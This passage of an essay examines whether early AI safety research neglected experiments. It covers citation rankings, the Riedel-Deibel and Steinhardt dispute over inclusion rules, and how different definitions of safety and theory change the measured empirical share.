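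### The most cited papers

Riedel and Deibel ranked the most cited safety papers of each year from 2016 to 2020, using Google Scholar counts. They found that the top of each ranking depended heavily on which papers they accepted as safety research. Papers on subjects such as self-driving cars and the interpretability of neural networks were often borderline, but they had larger audiences and could dominate the rankings. Riedel and Deibel suggested that readers start at the top and skip any paper they thought was not sufficiently about safety.

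Jacob Steinhardt complained that Riedel and Deibel had applied their inclusion rules unevenly, and his example shows how arbitrary the results could be. Their database included *AugMix*, a paper by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues on making image classifiers more robust, but left out another 2019 paper by Hendrycks that tests how classifiers cope with blurred or otherwise corrupted images. The omitted paper had four times as many citations and would have topped the list for 2019 by a wide margin. Steinhardt thought the main difference was that *AugMix* had co-authors at DeepMind, one of the organisations whose work Riedel and Deibel had searched for systematically.

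Riedel added the missing paper but expected to remove it later, because he thought someone would have written it anyway. He said he would drop most of DeepMind's similar papers for the same reason. Both papers are empirical, so a stricter and more consistent rule would make the list of most cited papers more theoretical.

Steinhardt also worried that research could stop being counted as part of the field because it had succeeded. His example was methods for proving that small changes to an input cannot change a neural network's answer. He thought the database would have included papers on this if a few people at MIRI had written them and other academics had ignored them. Instead, two early papers had shown promising approaches and many academics had joined in, so the subject now looked like ordinary machine learning. Steinhardt said he was biased because he had worked on some of this research,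 but any narrow count has this problem. Riedel answered that the hypothetical MIRI papers should not have qualified either.

Citations were also very unevenly spread among organisations. Riedel and Deibel divided each paper's citations equally among the organisations behind it, regardless of how much each had contributed, so a paper with 300 citations and three organisations gave each of them 100. The totals still differed so much that Riedel and Deibel replotted some of them at a larger scale to make the smaller ones readable.

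A few papers can produce a gap of that size. An organisation with one paper cited 1,000 times has twice as many citations as one with 50 papers cited ten times each. Riedel and Deibel listed CHAI, FHI, DeepMind and OpenAI as the largest contributors of technical papers. MIRI was not among them despite its large budget, and nobody could cite the results it kept private.

### Why experiments collect more citations

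An experimental paper can get far more citations than a theoretical one simply because its field is larger. Suppose 40 papers a year appear on logical uncertainty and 4,000 on reinforcement learning. If one in ten of the logical uncertainty papers cites a theoretical paper, and one in 100 of the reinforcement learning papers cites an experimental one, the theoretical paper gains four citations a year and the experimental paper gains 40. The experimental paper looks ten times as influential, although the share of its field that cites it is only a tenth as large.

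One remedy is to divide a paper's citations by the average for papers of the same age in the same field. A logic paper with 30 citations in a field where the average is 10 would score 3, and a machine learning paper with 300 where the average is 200 would score 1.5. But the score depends on which field is chosen. *AI Safety Gridworlds* would score much lower against deep learning papers than against other AI safety papers, and the choice is hardest for papers that belong to both fields.

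Older papers have also had longer to collect citations, so Riedel and Deibel did not compare the totals of different years. Even papers from the same year can be hard to compare. *Cheating Death in Damascus* would look unusually well cited for a 2020 paper because it had already been available as a preprint for three years. Citations of *Logical Induction* could be undercounted if they are divided between the full paper and the short conference version.

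Later fame probably distorts the totals most. Developers now train chatbots with descendants of Christiano's method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, and cite the 2017 paper when they describe their work. A citation from a developer who only wants a more useful product counts the same as one from someone trying to prevent a catastrophe, so a high count today reflects the success of chatbots as well as the paper's importance to safety researchers in 2017.

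For 2016 to 2019, it would be better to count only citations that safety papers made before 2020. Riedel and Deibel's software could not do this, because it retrieved each paper's current total without citation dates. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, one of the recent lists that follow citations from paper to paper, warns that its method underrepresents blog posts and anything else that isn't on arXiv. Much of the theory appeared in blog posts and other places outside arXiv.

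Reference lists can still show whether theoretical and empirical researchers used each other's work. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), DeepMind's plan for building on Christiano's method, names eight earlier works that helped define the problem, including *Concrete Problems* and three by MIRI researchers. The list may be partly a courtesy, but the paper says it builds on these works' definitions, so at least one laboratory known for experiments took some of its questions from theory.

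## How the rules of classification change the answer

The share of AI safety research that was experimental depends on which papers count as safety research and which of those count as experimental. These two decisions affect each other because several of the papers whose status as safety research is disputed are also hard to classify as theory or experiment.

### What counts as AI safety

Many researchers would define AI safety as research meant to prevent or reduce harm from AI. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) defends that definition but argues that people in the field often don't apply it. In practice they tend to treat catastrophes from future systems as central, and bias, misinformation and privacy as marginal. A count based on the definition will therefore be much larger than one based on how researchers use the term.

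Riedel and Deibel used a much narrower rule, based on whether the safety of transformative AI had motivated a paper or someone would probably have written it anyway. In 2020 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, challenged this rule in the comments under their announcement, and Jess Riedel replied.

Riedel explained that "motivated" meant the topic should be unusually likely to lead to results on the safety of transformative AI, and had nothing to do with the authors' altruism. He and Deibel couldn't include everything merely relevant to safety because there was far too much. They also didn't want to exclude people who avoided mentioning transformative AI because their colleagues would find it strange.

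Steinhardt thought that the database's compilers were in practice relying on the names of organisations. The database had a fairly full list of DeepMind's papers on adversarial robustness but omitted most such work done elsewhere. He thought this was particularly unfair to junior doctoral students. He said that Dan Hendrycks and Aditi Raghunathan would be at or near the top of the citation rankings in most years if the database included all their safety work.

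Verification was his clearest example. The database included a paper by Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Percy Liang on proving that a neural network resists small changes to its input. It left out papers on the same problem by Eric Wong and Jeremy Cohen, both from Zico Kolter's group. About half of DeepMind's robustness papers were on almost identical topics, and some built on Wong's.

Part of this bias came from the search, which rarely reached unaffiliated researchers. Riedel and Deibel had tried following citations and checking researchers' own web pages, but found too few new papers per hour of work.

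To expose this inconsistency, Steinhardt imagined MIRI papers on verification that other academics ignored. He thought the database would have accepted them, even though real papers that drew in many other researchers were a better result for safety.

Riedel said the MIRI papers shouldn't qualify either, but admitted that they might have been included anyway because MIRI would have explained their connection to transformative AI. Such an explanation would help a non-expert like him see the connection, or mislead him into seeing a stronger one than there was. If he found such inconsistencies, he would lean heavily towards excluding all the papers concerned.

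Steinhardt also suggested including early papers that started an important line of research, such as the first ones on adversarial examples. Riedel liked the idea but couldn't carry it out, because he was not an expert, the database was a side project, and citation totals would not help unless he knew how many came from safety papers.

Riedel's rule makes sense for a database meant for donors, who gain little by paying for research that would have happened anyway. But it is a poor way to measure whether the field neglected experiments, because the rule itself partly determines the answer. Companies and universities had their own reasons to test whether image classifiers were robust, while hardly anyone outside the safety groups would have written about logical uncertainty. If a group worried about catastrophe published five robustness experiments and five papers on logical uncertainty, Riedel's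 rule would probably exclude the experiments and count only the other five papers, making the group look entirely theoretical.

Steinhardt's suggestion would keep the early papers from lines of research that later grew and drop similar papers from lines that didn't, so it would measure success more than effort. It would probably favour experimental work, because experimental machine learning has many more people who might follow up a good idea.

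The charge of neglect is mostly about how people worried about catastrophe used their time. The best count for judging that charge includes everything they did to prevent it, even work that someone else would have done a year later. Such a count can include one of two identical papers and exclude the other because their authors had different aims. That would make no sense in a list of useful research, but it is acceptable in a record of what one group chose to do.

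Unfortunately, it is hard to judge aims from papers. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used a language model to screen papers from ten conferences held between 2020 and 2025. The model found 3,172 possible safety papers from their titles and abstracts, then kept the 2,182 for which safety was a main goal and not a side note. A second model agreed with the first on 85% of these decisions. Since most candidates passed, however, the two models would often have agreed by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If a is the actual agreement and c is the agreement expected by chance,

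κ = (a − c) / (1 − c).

Silva and Oduro reported a κ of 0.46, which means that agreement between the models exceeded chance by slightly less than half of the possible amount. It implies that c, the agreement expected by chance, was about 72%. Another statistic, which is less affected when one answer is much more common, was a more reassuring 0.79. One of the two researchers also checked 34 of the disagreements and agreed with the first model in 29.

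Definitions can change the count even when the coders agree. Silva and Oduro put work on the robustness and explanation of narrow or deployed models in a separate class, outside safety. Roytburg and Miller's *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), which covers some of the same conferences, counts robustness and explainability as safety. A paper like Wong's or Cohen's could therefore be included in one count and excluded from the other without a coding error in either.

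### What counts as theory

Classifying papers by their main result works well for a pure proof or a pure experiment. Three kinds of paper are harder.

Some papers present a formal model and then test it in a toy environment. A useful way to classify them is to ask whether the main argument depends on the test. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rourke described a machine that answers questions but has no reason to manipulate the people who read its answers, because it earns a reward only for answers that a program checks and deletes before anyone reads them. The two researchers also simulated such a machine to see how much this restriction hurt its performance. The safety argument doesn't depend on the simulation, so the paper is theoretical.

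Sebastian Schulze and Owain Evans studied a learning agent that is penalised each time it asks how well it is doing, as it might be if a person had to give each score. They proposed an algorithm for deciding when to ask, and in simulations it came close to the best possible behaviour in some settings where rival methods failed. The paper counts as a small experiment because, without the simulations, it would have an algorithm and some theoretical considerations but little evidence that the algorithm works.

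*Risks from Learned Optimization*, the 2019 paper on systems that learn unintended goals, is hard to classify for another reason. It is about trained neural networks, so a program that sorted papers by vocabulary might well put it with experimental machine learning, but it is theory because its argument is conceptual. Juric and colleagues called its central idea important for long-term research but wrote in 2020 that its relevance to current practice was "yet to be demonstrated".

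Critics who call early AI safety research "too theoretical" may mean that researchers argued when they could have tested, or that they studied idealized agents when they could have studied the machine learning systems people were building. *Risks from Learned Optimization* is open only to the first criticism, so some of these critics may not object to it. MIRI's later software projects may be open only to the second. A single split between theory and experiments can't represent both criticisms, so a careful count would record method and subject separately.

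Proofs about learning systems are the hardest of the three. Cohen's paper is on randomized smoothing, a way to make an image classifier harder to fool. The program makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, asks the network to label them all and gives the most common label as its answer. Let σ be the strength of the noise, and p the fraction of noisy copies that get the winning label. If p is above one half, no change to the image smaller than

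R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the answer. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and R measures the total change across all the pixels. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, R is 0.5 × 1.28, or 0.64.

The formula is a theorem that holds for any classifier. But if a network labels the noisy copies almost at random, p is low and the guarantee is useless. The only way to estimate p is to run the network on a sample of noisy copies. The paper could reasonably be called theoretical if its main result is taken to be the guarantee, or empirical if its main result is taken to be that the guarantee is useful for real networks.

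Of the papers Steinhardt wanted added, only Hendrycks's test of classifiers on corrupted images is plainly an experiment. Wong's and Cohen's are both about mathematical guarantees. This complicates his objection, because adding the papers would not simply make the field look more experimental.

Other researchers have drawn the line in different places. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers, calling a paper applied if its conclusions rested on data and theoretical if they rested on proofs, philosophical arguments, literature reviews or untested frameworks. Randomized smoothing would probably count as applied under this rule, since its author tested it. About 10% of the papers they reviewed presented algorithms with proofs, often without any test. Harding and Kirk-Giannini divide the field into non-empirical research and two kinds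 of empirical research, and they discuss debate between AI systems under one of the empirical kinds. But the paper that proposed debate counts as theory in this report, because its main results are a proposal and a theorem.

### One set of papers, four answers

The effect of these rules is easiest to see with a fixed set of papers. The annual reviewer discussed 38 technical works in the 2018 edition, excluding overviews, lists of examples, ethics and decision theory. Most of the classifications below are based on the reviewer's descriptions.

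| | Theoretical | Toy environment or small simulation | Larger simulations, trained networks or people | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aimed at risks from advanced AI | 19 | 5 | 6 | 30 |
| Other work on making AI reliable or understandable | 2 | 0 | 6 | 8 |

The narrow count includes only the first row, and the broad count also includes the second. The six experiments in the second row include a competition between attacks on image classifiers and defences against them, a system for sharing control between a person and a machine, and Google's safety measures for a program that controls cooling in its data centres. The two theoretical works are a paper on how much an AI model's explanations reveal about the model, and an argument that research on adversarial examples had focused on too narrow a class of attacks.

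| Empirical share | Toy experiments count as empirical | Toy experiments count as theory |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow count (30 works) | 37% | 20% |
| Broad count (38 works) | 45% | 32% |

The highest figure is more than twice the lowest, although the papers are the same. In this set, how toy experiments are classified changes the share by 13 to 17 percentage points, and how safety is defined changes it by 8 to 12.

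Several of the 38 could be classified differently. Paul Christiano and colleagues tested amplification only on algorithmic problems, and treating that test as a toy experiment would lower the lowest figure to 17%. Two of the eight works in the second row came from CHAI. Classifying by research group instead of by paper would move them into the narrow count, but would raise its shares by only one or two percentage points.

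Experiments are a minority in all four cells, but this depends on which papers are counted. The reviewer was looking for work relevant to existential risk, so the broad count is much too small. The review's bibliography lists at least nine more experiments that the text doesn't discuss, including studies of how people want a self-driving car to drive and how a network can recognise unfamiliar inputs. Adding those nine raises the experimental share in the two broad cells to 55% and 45%. This overcorrects, because it leaves out the theoretical papers that the text also skips, but it shows that experiments could be a majority under the broad definition.

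Using a different source can change the answer much more than either rule does. Of the conference papers that Silva and Oduro classified as safety research, 94% relied on automated measurements and only 37 of 2,182 were on agent foundations. Those papers are from later years, when there was far more to experiment on, and from conferences that favour experiments, so the 94% figure can't be used to infer what the safety groups were doing in 2018.

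### Which kinds of neglect can be measured

If neglect means a small share of the field's work, researchers can measure it after fixing the set of papers and both rules. For the works this reviewer discussed in 2018, the empirical share was between 20% and 45%. For the whole field, researchers can only set bounds on the share, because no list covers everything and MIRI kept most of its results private.

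The total amount of experimental work can't be measured exactly either, but a minimum is easier to defend for the total than for the share, because finding a missing paper can lower the empirical share but can't reduce the number of experiments. The 2018 review discusses at least six experiments by the strictest rules and 17 by the loosest. Headcounts measure effort better, but they depend on guesses about the companies.

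Mainstream machine learning researchers did far more work on robustness than the safety groups did, under any reasonable definition of safety research. There is no reliable ratio, because it depends on how much ordinary engineering counts as safety. In the papers that Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh reviewed, the most common risk was noise and outliers in data, and the most common kind of research was new algorithms tested by experiment. But Juric and colleagues found little research of any kind on reward hacking or on machines that accept interruption, so the safety groups can't have been far behind other researchers on those subjects.

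The remaining meaning is that researchers ran fewer experiments than they should have, given the opportunities at the time. Counting can't settle whether this is true, because the answer depends on a judgement about what researchers would have learned from the experiments they didn't run.

A sceptic could conclude that the question is badly formed, because AI safety had no agreed boundary in these years and many of its papers contain both theory and experiments. The strictest rules give an empirical share of 20% and conference papers give 94%, so someone can make the field look mostly theoretical or mostly empirical by choosing between them. Better data would not settle a disagreement about which data to use. Under Riedel's rule, an experimental subject can even stop counting as AI safety because it has succeeded. And since "neglected" means that something got less than it deserved, people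 who agreed on the numbers would still argue about how much experiments deserved.

This is a good argument against using any single figure for the field, but it doesn't show that there is nothing to measure. Governments publish several unemployment rates, which differ in whether they include people who have given up looking for work. Unemployment is still meaningful, but anyone making a claim about it has to say which rate they are using. Similarly, the 20% figure describes what people worried about catastrophe were writing, while the 94% figure describes what large conferences accepted. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that the right definition of AI safety depends on what people need it for. They use this to defend a broad definition for setting research priorities and policy, but the same reasoning favours a narrow one for judging how a small group of people spent its time.

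Evidence can also help resolve disagreement about what experiments deserved. In November 2017, DeepMind released its gridworlds, a set of safety experiments that were free for anyone to use. A year later, the annual reviewer found that only one of the papers citing the gridworlds had used them, as had a blog post by Alexander Turner. Whether such low use was neglect depends on how much researchers can learn from experiments on a grid of squares.

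A critic's view of toy experiments therefore affects both halves of the charge. A critic who regards them as illustrations of theory will count fewer real experiments, but can't blame the field for leaving the gridworlds unused and must point to larger experiments that were possible at the time. Some clearly were, since researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind had trained agents from human preferences by 2017, and in 2018 they combined those preferences with human demonstrations in Atari games. It is harder to show that other groups had the staff and computing power to do something similar, and that they would have learned more from it than from the theory they wrote.
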